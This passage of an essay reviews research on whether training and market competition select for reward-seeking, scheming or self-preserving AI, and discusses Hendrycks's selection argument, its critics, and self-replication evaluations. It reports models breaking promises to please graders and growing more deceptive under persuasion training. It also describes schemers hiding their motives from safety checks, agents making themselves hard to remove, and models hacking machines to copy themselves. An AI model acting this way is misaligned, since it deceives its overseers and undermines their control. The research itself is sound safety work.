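Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from another model. At least five kinds of motive could produce good behaviour during this training:

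- The agent may have the *intended goal*, such as following its instructions.
- A *reward-seeker* wants the reward itself.
- An *influence-seeker* wants its present motives to go on shaping the AI's behaviour once people put it to use.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and scores well so that it will later be in a position to get it.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motives and habits that together earn a high score.

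Developers who see only good scores can't tell which of these they have. The differences appear in other situations, such as when developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, or when nobody supervises the AI any longer.

| Motive | Offered a high reward for a harmful act | Without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Declines | Carries on as intended |
| Reward | Accepts | Unclear, but may act as if training continued |
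| Its own influence | Declines, to hide its motive | Tries to remain in use |
| Another long-term goal | Probably declines, to hide its motive | Seeks power to pursue that goal |
| Patchwork of habits | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits |

If the scoring has flaws, the intended goal is at a disadvantage. Suppose 2 of 100 tests contain mistakes, so that only wrong code passes them. An agent that wants to write correct code passes 98, while an agent that wants reward and spots the mistakes passes 100. Training then pushes slightly against the motive developers wanted. Developers can correct the tests, and they can also change the instructions during training to ask for code that passes every test, so that an agent that exploits the mistakes is still doing as it was told. Researchers call this second remedy inoculation prompting.

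An AI won't necessarily end up with the motive that scores highest in training. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to evidence that shifts a prior probability, and the priors don't all favour the same motive. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to reason from its goal to the need for a good score, and training may favour a motive that skips this step. A schemer that only ever earns reward might also lose its original goal through disuse. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have raised their score, in which case training couldn't reinforce them.

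The behavioral selection model leaves out some potentially important effects. For example, an early penalty might stop an AI from ever trying a strategy that would have worked well later. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), names how an AI's reflection could change its motives as the most important omission. An AI that thinks about what it wants might come to want something else, and its training score wouldn't predict the result.

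### A test for reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is easily confused with reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. An AI in a boat-racing game spun in circles because this earned points. This was reward hacking, but the AI had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a model might consider faking a test result, but do the work properly because it decides a grader would probably catch the fake. That model is seeking reward, even though its behaviour looks perfect.

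Looking for misbehaviour will therefore miss some reward-seekers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead changed what models believed about their graders and tested whether the models' behaviour shifted to match. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception and related risks in AI. They trained models further on invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They chose this over stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

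Early trials exposed a difficulty. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore made the two sides disagree. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred style *f* and users preferred the alternative, and a second copy learned the reverse. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates at which the two copies use *f*, the measure is

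gap = logit *R*₁ − logit *R*₂, where logit *x* = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the team trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different points during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. When it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, the late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise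 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 at the earlier checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

The late checkpoint also broke its promise in most cases before it had read any of the documents. It did so about as often after learning that the grader valued task completion, but almost never after learning that the grader valued honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended largely on what it thought would score well.

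Results on coding style support the same conclusion. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training when averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The gap changed comparatively little when the researchers set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to the documents in general. In a separate experiment, the grader's preferences shifted the behaviour of versions of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

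This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval over what its developers want. It comes from coding and related tasks, and from checkpoints without safety training, so we can't infer from it how common the motive is in released models. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal, a distinction that matters a great deal to the question of evolutionary goals.

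### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model that learns a separate trick for each task has to start again when the task changes, but a model that works out what the grader will reward can use the same strategy on every task. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research develop a general theory of such effects in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

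An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* (2026), helps to explain why. It resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how one type displaces another. In its simplest form, let *p* be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, and let *s* and *d* be its average scores with and without such reasoning. Then

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *d*).

Reward-seeking spreads as long as *s* is greater than *d*. Suppose it starts in 1 attempt in 1,000, with *s* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5. It reaches half of all attempts after about 69 units of time, where the speed of learning sets the length of a unit. But the model also gets better at doing the tasks directly, and if that skill caught up completely after 30 units, reward-seeking would stop spreading at about 2% of attempts.

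The outcome therefore depends on whether the AI learns the skills specific to each environment faster than it learns a strategy that works in all of them, and more varied training favors the general strategy. A million attempts spread over 10 environments allow 100,000 in each, enough to learn the specific skills. Spread over 10,000 environments, they allow only 100 in each, but the AI can still learn the general strategy from all million attempts. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided there are enough environments. The number of environments required follows an approximate power law, so each tenfold reduction in reward-seeking's starting frequency multiplies that number by roughly the same factor.

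This result assumes that reasoning about reward improves scores on average, and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as direct skill does. Either assumption could be false. As a commenter on the post pointed out, arithmetic also carries over to many tasks. So do careful reading and honest checking of one's work, and varied training might favour these skills over reasoning about reward. Developers already use about a million environments, so they are testing the prediction on a large scale, whether or not they intend to.

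### When the score is an audience's approval

Drexler worries less about AI that fights for survival than about AI that becomes too good at pleasing people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, provide some evidence for this concern. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings, and looked at what else changed:

| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
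| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The audience's choices rewarded persuasion, and the models became more deceptive as they became more persuasive, even when instructed to stay truthful. The results don't reveal a motive, because a model might have learned that a certain kind of claim persuades audiences without wanting votes or sales, much as the boat learned to spin. Competition among companies selling such models could add to the pressure to deceive, but here training alone was enough to increase deception.

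A different scoring rule can have the opposite effect. OpenAI researchers rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found broad improvements on tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 rounds of training, the model behaved better in areas the training hadn't covered and was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

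So the same method made some models more deceptive and others more truthful, depending on what it rewarded. That fits the comparison with dog breeding better than the idea that selection always produces selfishness. But a model that wanted only reward would also learn to act truthfully if truthfulness was rewarded, so good test results can't establish what a model wants.

### Wanting reward and wanting to replicate

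An AI that seeks reward doesn't necessarily want to survive or multiply, and seeking reward can conflict with both. If developers offer it a high reward for a harmful act, it accepts, even if it knows they will then train this tendency out of it. It resembles a person who uses contraception, because both pursue what selection led them to want at the expense of passing on their own traits.

An AI that wants reward may also be easier to satisfy than one that wants as many copies of itself as possible, since developers can provide a high score at very little expense, but no number of copies would be enough. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares some unintended AI preferences to hunger, which past selection made powerful but most people can now satisfy cheaply. It proposes giving an AI what it wants in such cases, so that it has no reason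 to get around its developers' control.

Reward-seeking could still lead to behaviour that people associate with evolved creatures. In the extreme case, Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker might try to seize the process that assigns its rewards. It would then have a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, but only as a means to reward, like Ring and Orseau's agent with the delusion box.

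Training might also turn some of these means into final goals, as evolution did with hunger. The *AI Goals Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, lists knowledge, power and resources among the things an AI might come to want because they were associated with high scores in training. An AI that wanted resources for their own sake would be close to having an evolutionary goal, even though nobody had selected it for making copies. For this to happen, gathering resources would have to regularly improve the AI's scores on its training tasks.

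Mallen and Shlegeris's influence-seeker comes closest, since it wants its own motives to persist. In their basic model, reinforcement learning gives it no advantage over a reward-seeker, because both can earn the maximum score. But developers also test models before release and retrain or discard those that behave badly. A reward-seeker may reveal its motives by accepting an offer of reward for causing harm. An influence-seeker or a schemer has good reason to decline. If developers can't recognise these motives, safety checks may favour the models that have them.

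The checks also favour the intended goal, and an AI with something to hide can misjudge when developers are watching. None of these experiments has found an influence-seeker, but they weren't designed to distinguish one from other models that seek approval. Offering an influence-seeker a reward for doing harm wouldn't expose it either, because it would decline as a well-behaved model does. Mallen and Shlegeris see more promise in methods that examine a model's internal computations, which it can't manipulate as easily as its behaviour, though they doubt these methods are yet robust enough to shape its motives.

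## Does competition between developers select for selfish AI?

Developers compete for customers, whose choices help decide which models spread. A developer that trains a harmful but profitable trait out of its model may lose business to one that leaves the trait in. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armed forces will therefore tend to produce selfish AI, even if most developers don't want it.

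### From competition to selfishness

His argument has four steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, because developers make many different AIs, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works best.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
3. The mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature are unlikely to make AIs altruistic towards humans.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish.

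Competition also leads people to hand over decisions to AI. In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, a company at first checks everything its AI produces. After months or years without having to correct the AI, it drops the checks to save money, and later gives the AI open-ended tasks, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Later writers call such a process gradual disempowerment. Armed forces face a harsher version of this choice. If leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but will certainly lose the war without them, they may accept the risk.

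Hendrycks illustrates how selfish traits spread by imagining one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. He also compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that is tightly integrated into a company's operations. The integrated one is more likely to be running next year, whether or not it wants to survive.

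Animals do sometimes help each other at a cost to themselves. Hendrycks goes through the main explanations and finds that they give AIs more reason to help each other than to help us:

| Source of altruism | How it works | Why it may not protect humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Those who help get help in return, either directly or through a good reputation | Humans will have little to offer far more capable AIs |
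| Kinship | Helping relatives spreads shared genes | AIs have much more in common with each other than with us |
| Group selection | Cooperative groups outcompete other groups | Groups of AIs may do better without humans |
| Moral reasoning | Intelligent beings discover that harming others is wrong | AIs might reach moral conclusions that are bad for humans, or not act on them |

Under Hamilton's rule for kinship, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the helper and recipient are related, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. Exact copies of an AI have an *r* of 1, so selection favours helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Because *r* is roughly 0 between an AI and a human, no benefit to the human is large enough for selection to favour the AI helping.

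Hendrycks's treatment of reciprocity is less convincing because it applies to a later period than the first step of his argument. He accepts that reciprocity makes sense while humans can still benefit AIs. AIs spread at first because people choose to copy them, and as long as that is true, people have something very valuable to offer. His third step therefore requires AIs that no longer depend on people to reproduce, and competition between developers doesn't by itself produce those.

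### Which premises are certain

Hendrycks is most confident that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He thinks that variation is likely and that AIs "straightforwardly" meet the other two. In his lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), he writes that humans and the environment "will select fitter models". He regards natural selection as assured once the conditions hold, and only its strength as uncertain. He expects it to be stronger if AIs adapt quickly, vary a lot, and face intense economic or international competition.

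He is more cautious about the most important steps in his argument. He writes that natural selection "may" be a dominant force in AI development and that it "tends" to produce selfishness. Yet he concludes that AIs will "likely" be selfish, and states in his abstract that competitive pressures "will" give rise to AIs that deceive others and gain power.

The conclusion is stronger than these premises support. Suppose there is a 50% chance that selection comes to dominate AI development and, if it does, an 80% chance that it makes the most influential AIs selfish. The chance of selfish AI by this route is then 40%. For that chance to exceed 50%, the first probability would have to exceed 62.5%, which is more than "may" conveys.

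Hendrycks thinks people can resist the tendency, and proposes several countermeasures. Developers could give an AI better objectives, for example by having it simulate a "moral parliament" in which delegates for different ethical theories negotiate over what it should do. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and use tools to inspect the AI's internal workings. Governments could regulate AI, and cooperative AIs could work together, with human help, to restrain any AI that tries to seize power.

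He expects each of these measures to have gaps, so he recommends combining them. He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because this would make it harder for people to remove harmful ones. Finally, he urges companies and nations to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". Only this last proposal would remove the competition that the other measures have to work against.

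### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accept the first step of the argument but deny that selfishness follows. They use Darwinian spaces, a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. According to O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the framework places populations on several scales instead of sorting them by whether they meet Lewontin's conditions. The scales include how faithfully offspring inherit traits, how much individuals vary, how strongly they compete, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on accidents such as lightning. Populations that score high are "paradigm" cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, while others are marginal.

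AI differs from paradigm cases of evolution in how it is copied. Evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect, since errors supply new variants. According to a source that Boudry and Friederich cite, cells with a nucleus generally make no more than one error per ten billion DNA letters copied. Computers can copy a model exactly, so most variation in AI probably comes from deliberate changes. Boudry and Friederich criticise Hendrycks for not saying where he expects the variation to come from.

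Inheritance in AI is also less orderly, because developers borrow freely from competitors and from openly published models. This borrowing may weaken selection between lineages, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but it can also help a harmful trait spread. If removing a safety check makes one product sell better, rivals can remove theirs the following week, well before competition would have driven them out of the market.

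Biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes, whereas engineers can redesign a system from scratch. They can therefore abandon a dangerous design in a single step if they want to.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the role of intelligent agents in directing AI development. Engineers choose which variants to make and which to keep, and the second choice affects the result more. Even if the variants arose at random, engineers could keep the docile ones.

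O'Connor warns that positions in a Darwinian space are hard to measure. One scale measures how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. A population where trait changes have moderate effects on fitness could get the same average score as one where half the possible changes have no effect and the other half have drastic effects, although the two would evolve differently. Boudry and Friederich don't try to give AI scores, and their conclusion doesn't depend on them. Harmful traits could still spread through a population that was far from the Darwinian paradigm on every scale, if its selectors rewarded those traits.

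### What breeders reward

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI fully domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to develop and release. For example, OpenAI chose to develop GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

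Critics accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, which dog breeding also meets, but then predicts selfishness from what happens when nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. This is a good objection to much of his evidence. His examples include lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young, and no breeder selected either species for its behaviour.

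Hendrycks anticipates the objection in an appendix, arguing that competition limits what people can choose. A company that must adopt the most competitive AI or go out of business isn't free to select for docility. If people mostly select AIs for competitiveness, he sees little point in calling the process artificial selection.

In a popular summary of his paper with Friederich, Boudry replies that even rival nations don't want AIs that might turn against their makers. An army may want robots that kill its enemies, but not ones that kill their operators for getting in the way. Boudry is right about what armies want, but an army may still take a 10% risk that its robots will turn on their operators. Boudry and Friederich also caution that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army that selects AIs for lethality has domesticated them too.

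Breeders also select for what they measure, which may not be what they want. Heylighen cites AI's tendency to flatter users as evidence that selection has made it submissive, the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks lists the same tendency among the traits that could help an AI spread at people's expense. Both are describing the same process, in which people reward answers they like and get more of them, whether or not the answers are true. Similarly, when El and Zou rewarded models for winning sales and votes, the models became more deceptive.

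The variety of people selecting AIs may provide some protection. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced today's crops and breeds, and argues that AIs are less likely to converge on a single type if their users also want different things. But this only helps where users' wishes differ. Most businesses want lower costs and higher sales, so they will tend to push AI in the same direction on both.

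### Aeroplanes, reactors and potatoes

Boudry and Friederich give two examples of dangerous technologies that became safer despite competition. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can lose its reputation and business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste, although critics once predicted that competition between providers would erode safety. In his summary, Boudry writes that the main reason for this improvement in safety, apart from the technology's intrinsic safety, is public fear of radiation.

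Boudry and Friederich also discuss two reasons why AI might be harder to make safe. A reactor has a few well-understood ways to fail, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI could cause harm in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aeroplanes much better than the inner workings of AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing how heredity works. They conclude that neither difference makes selection blind or makes it favour selfishness.

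However, their own account of breeding shows how this could go wrong. Potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants without selecting for poison. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) looked for a similar effect in AI, with a simulated market in place of a breeder. The researchers designed the experiment to meet the conditions Hendrycks describes and chose a setting in which selection for one trait could bring correlated traits with it. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market didn't directly reward. This shows that the effect is possible, but because the researchers designed the market to demonstrate it, we can't infer how common it is in real markets.

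### Two agents in one market

Customers can favour a dangerous product even when it is worth less to society as a whole. Suppose companies can choose between two AI agents. The cautious one earns its user 100 a month. The less cautious one skips some checks and earns 120, but each month it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that does 50,000 worth of damage. The damage averages 50 a month, so the less cautious agent is worth 120 − 50 = 70 a month to society, compared with 100 for the cautious one.

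If a company considers only its own finances and has to pay a share *s* of any damage, the less cautious agent is worth 120 − 50*s* to it. This is more than the other agent's 100 whenever *s* is below 0.4.

Suppose the less cautious agent starts with 1% of the market, and the number of companies using each agent grows in proportion to what that agent is worth to them. The ratio of the less cautious agent's market share to the more cautious agent's is then multiplied by (120 − 50*s*)/100 each month.

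| Share of damage the user pays | Monthly value of the less cautious agent to its user | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | Reaches half the market in about 25 months |
| 20% | 110 | Reaches half the market in about 48 months |
| 40% | 100 | Stays at 1% |
| 60% | 90 | Its share halves about every 7 months |
| 100% | 70 | Its share halves about every 2 months |

The agents and the intensity of competition are the same in every row, and the rows differ only in who pays for accidents. The less cautious agent spreads if the extra money it earns exceeds the damage its user expects to pay for, and it makes society worse off if that extra money is less than the total damage. When the extra money falls between these two amounts, competition favours the less cautious agent even though it does more harm than good.

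The calculation assumes that companies take rare accidents into account before they happen. After four years, about 95% of the companies that use the less cautious agent won't have had an accident (0.999⁴⁸ ≈ 0.95). If they judge by experience, they will prefer that agent even if the law makes them pay for all the damage. Compulsory insurance would help, because companies would pay for the risk from the start, through a premium of about 50 a month.

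Some companies may choose the cautious agent because they don't want to hurt anyone. But if companies pay 20% of the damage their agents cause, the cautious ones earn 100 a month while less scrupulous rivals earn 110, and the cautious ones may gradually lose ground. This is Hendrycks's point about constrained choice. Even if most companies prefer caution, the less cautious agent could still displace the cautious one.

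The same reasoning helps explain the historical examples. Airline passengers are on the plane when it crashes, and crashes make the news, so customers have good reason to reward safety. People who live near a reactor bear risks for everyone who uses its electricity, but regulation forced the operators to take those risks seriously. Neither case shows that competition makes technology safe when third parties bear the harm and neither the seller nor the buyer has to pay for it.

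Tobacco is a less reassuring example. Smokers bear much of the harm themselves, but only many years later, and they may be addicted by the time they want to stop. Boudry accepts that people could breed AI for engagement, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He argues that the harm would come from human intentions, such as making a profit, rather than from blind evolution. He seems right about the cause, but this does little to make the outcome less worrying.

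However, the agent that spreads in this example has no goals for its own benefit. It takes risks for its user and might have no preference against being switched off. Hendrycks would call its behaviour selfish because it spreads at other people's expense, but Boudry and Friederich would not, because its own survival isn't among its goals. Market competition can therefore select for harmful AI quite easily, but further conditions are needed for it to select for AI with evolutionary goals.

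### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments on a subject that biologists and economists routinely model formally. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he asked for a model that included two simple assumptions.

The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please people, at least for a while. He doubted that this would favour ruthlessness, since most people don't look for ruthless employees or research assistants.

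The second is that people can use principal–agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results. If an AI doesn't mind risk, its employer could charge it a fixed fee and let it keep everything it earns beyond that, so that it benefits from every improvement in its work. An AI that dislikes risk would need some guaranteed reward, so it would put in less effort. If AIs stopped trying altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would remove them.

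Cowen also thought Hendrycks's evidence on incentives was weak. It included stories about a dog in Paris that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and about people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty. Cowen wondered how often dogs do this, and suspected that the cobra story was false.

The two-agent market includes his first assumption, because companies adopt whichever agent pleases them more. The less cautious agent still spreads if most of the damage falls on other people. His second assumption doesn't solve this problem, because a contract gives an AI a reason to serve its employer, not the people its employer might harm. Contracts also work only if the employer can observe the results and the AI values what the contract offers.

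So Cowen's assumptions don't guarantee a good outcome, but he was right to ask for a model. There is no general answer to whether selection favours selfishness, but people can measure and change how much of the harm buyers bear.

Cowen later repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk. According to *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*, people concerned about AI risk mostly ignored him, partly because a model has enough adjustable parts to support any conclusion. The two-agent market has this weakness, since changing *s* reverses the result. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model* describes a preliminary attempt in which AIs become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. Cowen agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". Harris and Lo and Zhao have since developed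 more detailed models of selection among AIs.

### Agents that are hard to replace

Competition would favour an AI's own persistence only if people kept AIs that they would be better off without. This could happen if an AI is expensive to remove. Suppose an agent has become so entangled with a company's records and software that replacing it would cost 500, while a better agent would earn the company an extra 10 a month. The company would need 50 months to recover the cost. If it plans only three years ahead, it will keep the agent it has.

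Selection then favors entanglement, which makes an agent hard to remove and so helps it persist at its user's expense. A buyer who foresaw this would insist on an agent that is easy to remove, so entanglement spreads only if buyers overlook it or have no alternative. Entanglement doesn't require goals, since ordinary software can be hard to replace too. It would lead to an evolutionary goal only if some agents planned to make themselves hard to remove and their successors inherited this tendency.

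Like the influence-seeker described earlier, such an agent would do better to hide this tendency from developers. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI that understood its situation would do this, but they object that the argument risks being circular, because an AI that hides selfish aims must already have them.

This objection isn't decisive, because selection always works on variants that already exist, and training might occasionally produce an AI that wants to stay in use. Their other objection is stronger. They argue that natural selection could produce selfish AI only if AIs became slightly more selfish in each of many generations without developers ever responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. Boudry adds that AI companies retrain their models when they notice deceptive behaviour, which makes deception a disadvantage. This applies only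 to deception the companies notice, but it means a selfish trait has to escape detection repeatedly to build up.

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that AIs would seek dominance and resist being switched off if they escaped human control, or "went feral", and competed for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations without human supervision. Boudry repeated this view in a 2026 exchange with three researchers who had published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He and Friederich quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of the factory that builds the next generation, and the winners get to reproduce without having to please any customers.

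## What changes if AI reproduces outside human control?

So far, people have decided which AI systems to copy. An AI that could find its own computing power and run copies of itself on it could spread without pleasing a developer or a customer, as long as it made copies faster than people removed them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI may soon become "evolvable". In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define this as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

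In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. Engineers do this when they vary a prompt or a model many times and keep whichever version scores best on a benchmark. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and nobody chooses which versions succeed. Breeder scenarios correspond to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, and ecosystem scenarios to what they call going feral.

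In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues suggest that AI becoming able to evolve towards greater complexity may matter more than AI matching human intelligence. Viruses do great harm without any intelligence, so a replicating AI could be dangerous well before it became superintelligent.

Such an AI might also evolve much faster than a virus. An AI that learns a skill can pass it on to its copies, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength he gained at the forge. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, says that evolvable AI could also improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. It could borrow code too, much as bacteria sometimes take up genes from unrelated bacteria, which is one way that antibiotic resistance spreads. According to the technology magazine Stuff, the paper suggests that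 a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find existing code that provides them.

Boudry and Friederich argue that foresight and borrowing make AI development less Darwinian, and they are right that selection then explains less of the result. But foresight has been a safeguard because it was the developers' foresight. If an AI used foresight to make its own copies harder to remove, the process would be more dangerous even though it was less Darwinian.

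### What evolved in Tierra and Avida

Researchers have been running small ecosystems of self-copying programs for more than thirty years. The ecologist Tom Ray built one of the first, Tierra, as a virtual computer inside a real one. He started it with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and he set no other task. The copies competed for memory and processor time, and copying errors made them vary.

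The review *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that shorter programs spread first, because they copied themselves faster. Then parasites appeared, which could reproduce only with the help of other programs. One common type, with just 45 instructions, had lost the code for copying and ran its neighbours' code instead. Programs immune to the parasites appeared later, as did hyper-parasites, which exploited them. Some programs eventually exchanged code and cooperated.

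Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, gives researchers more control. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that each program copies itself one instruction at a time, and that researchers can give extra processor time to programs that perform tasks such as adding two numbers. The extra time lets those programs copy themselves faster. Without such rewards, the program that copies itself fastest under the prevailing conditions comes to dominate, according to *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*.

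Ofria once tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds began to rise. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received inputs that only the test environment supplied. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs resembled those of the main environment. Programs then evolved that randomly used their faster method only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by luck.

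The test deleted programs that copied quickly while Ofria was measuring them, so programs that copied quickly only at other times took over. Selection for replication and an imperfect test were enough to produce something that looks like deception, even though none of these programs could represent a test, let alone intend to cheat on one. This strongly supports the population claim, that good replicators take over, but not the content claim, because the programs had no goals.

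It is less clear how much we can learn about capable AI from such simple programs. Ray and Ofria began with programs that already copied themselves, in worlds that made copying easy, whereas a language model would need to get access to another computer that can run it. Small details of the environment can also change what evolves. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami recalls mornings when his team found that a software bug had sent evolution in a strange direction overnight. The experiments are therefore good evidence that parasites and evasion are common results of uncontrolled replication, but little evidence of how soon AI would produce them. A capable AI might copy itself far more slowly than a program in Tierra, but it could plan instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

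### Can AI models copy themselves yet?

In an early evaluation in late 2024, two open models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, the systems copied both their weights and the software around them, and adapted when something went wrong, but fell short of the standard for "autonomous replication and adaptation" set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The term refers to a model that deploys and spreads itself without human control.

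In 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported a harder test, in which models had to break into another computer and start a working copy there.

| Model that did the copying | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

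The highest figure doesn't measure self-replication in the strict sense, because Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download, instead of a copy of its own weights. If that copy went on to make another, it would succeed at Qwen's rate rather than Opus's. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and Palisade Research found that a successful copy could repeat the process on a new target.

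In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts told Live Science they doubted that large models could spread this way in practice. A large model's files can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving them around a monitored network would attract attention. One expert worried more about human attackers using AI than about AI moving across the internet on its own.

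Smaller models largely avoid this problem. A model with 9 billion parameters needs only about 4.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, which is common. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months away from replicating on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the separate steps, but made mistakes when carrying out the whole sequence.

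Larger models, starting with GLM-5.2, could complete the sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match them by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Their warning is therefore a forecast from partial results, and they did not report a replicator spreading in the wild.

They expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off. Doubling every three days would still turn one copy into about a million in 60 days, provided there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody removed any copies. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

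### From one copy to an evolving population

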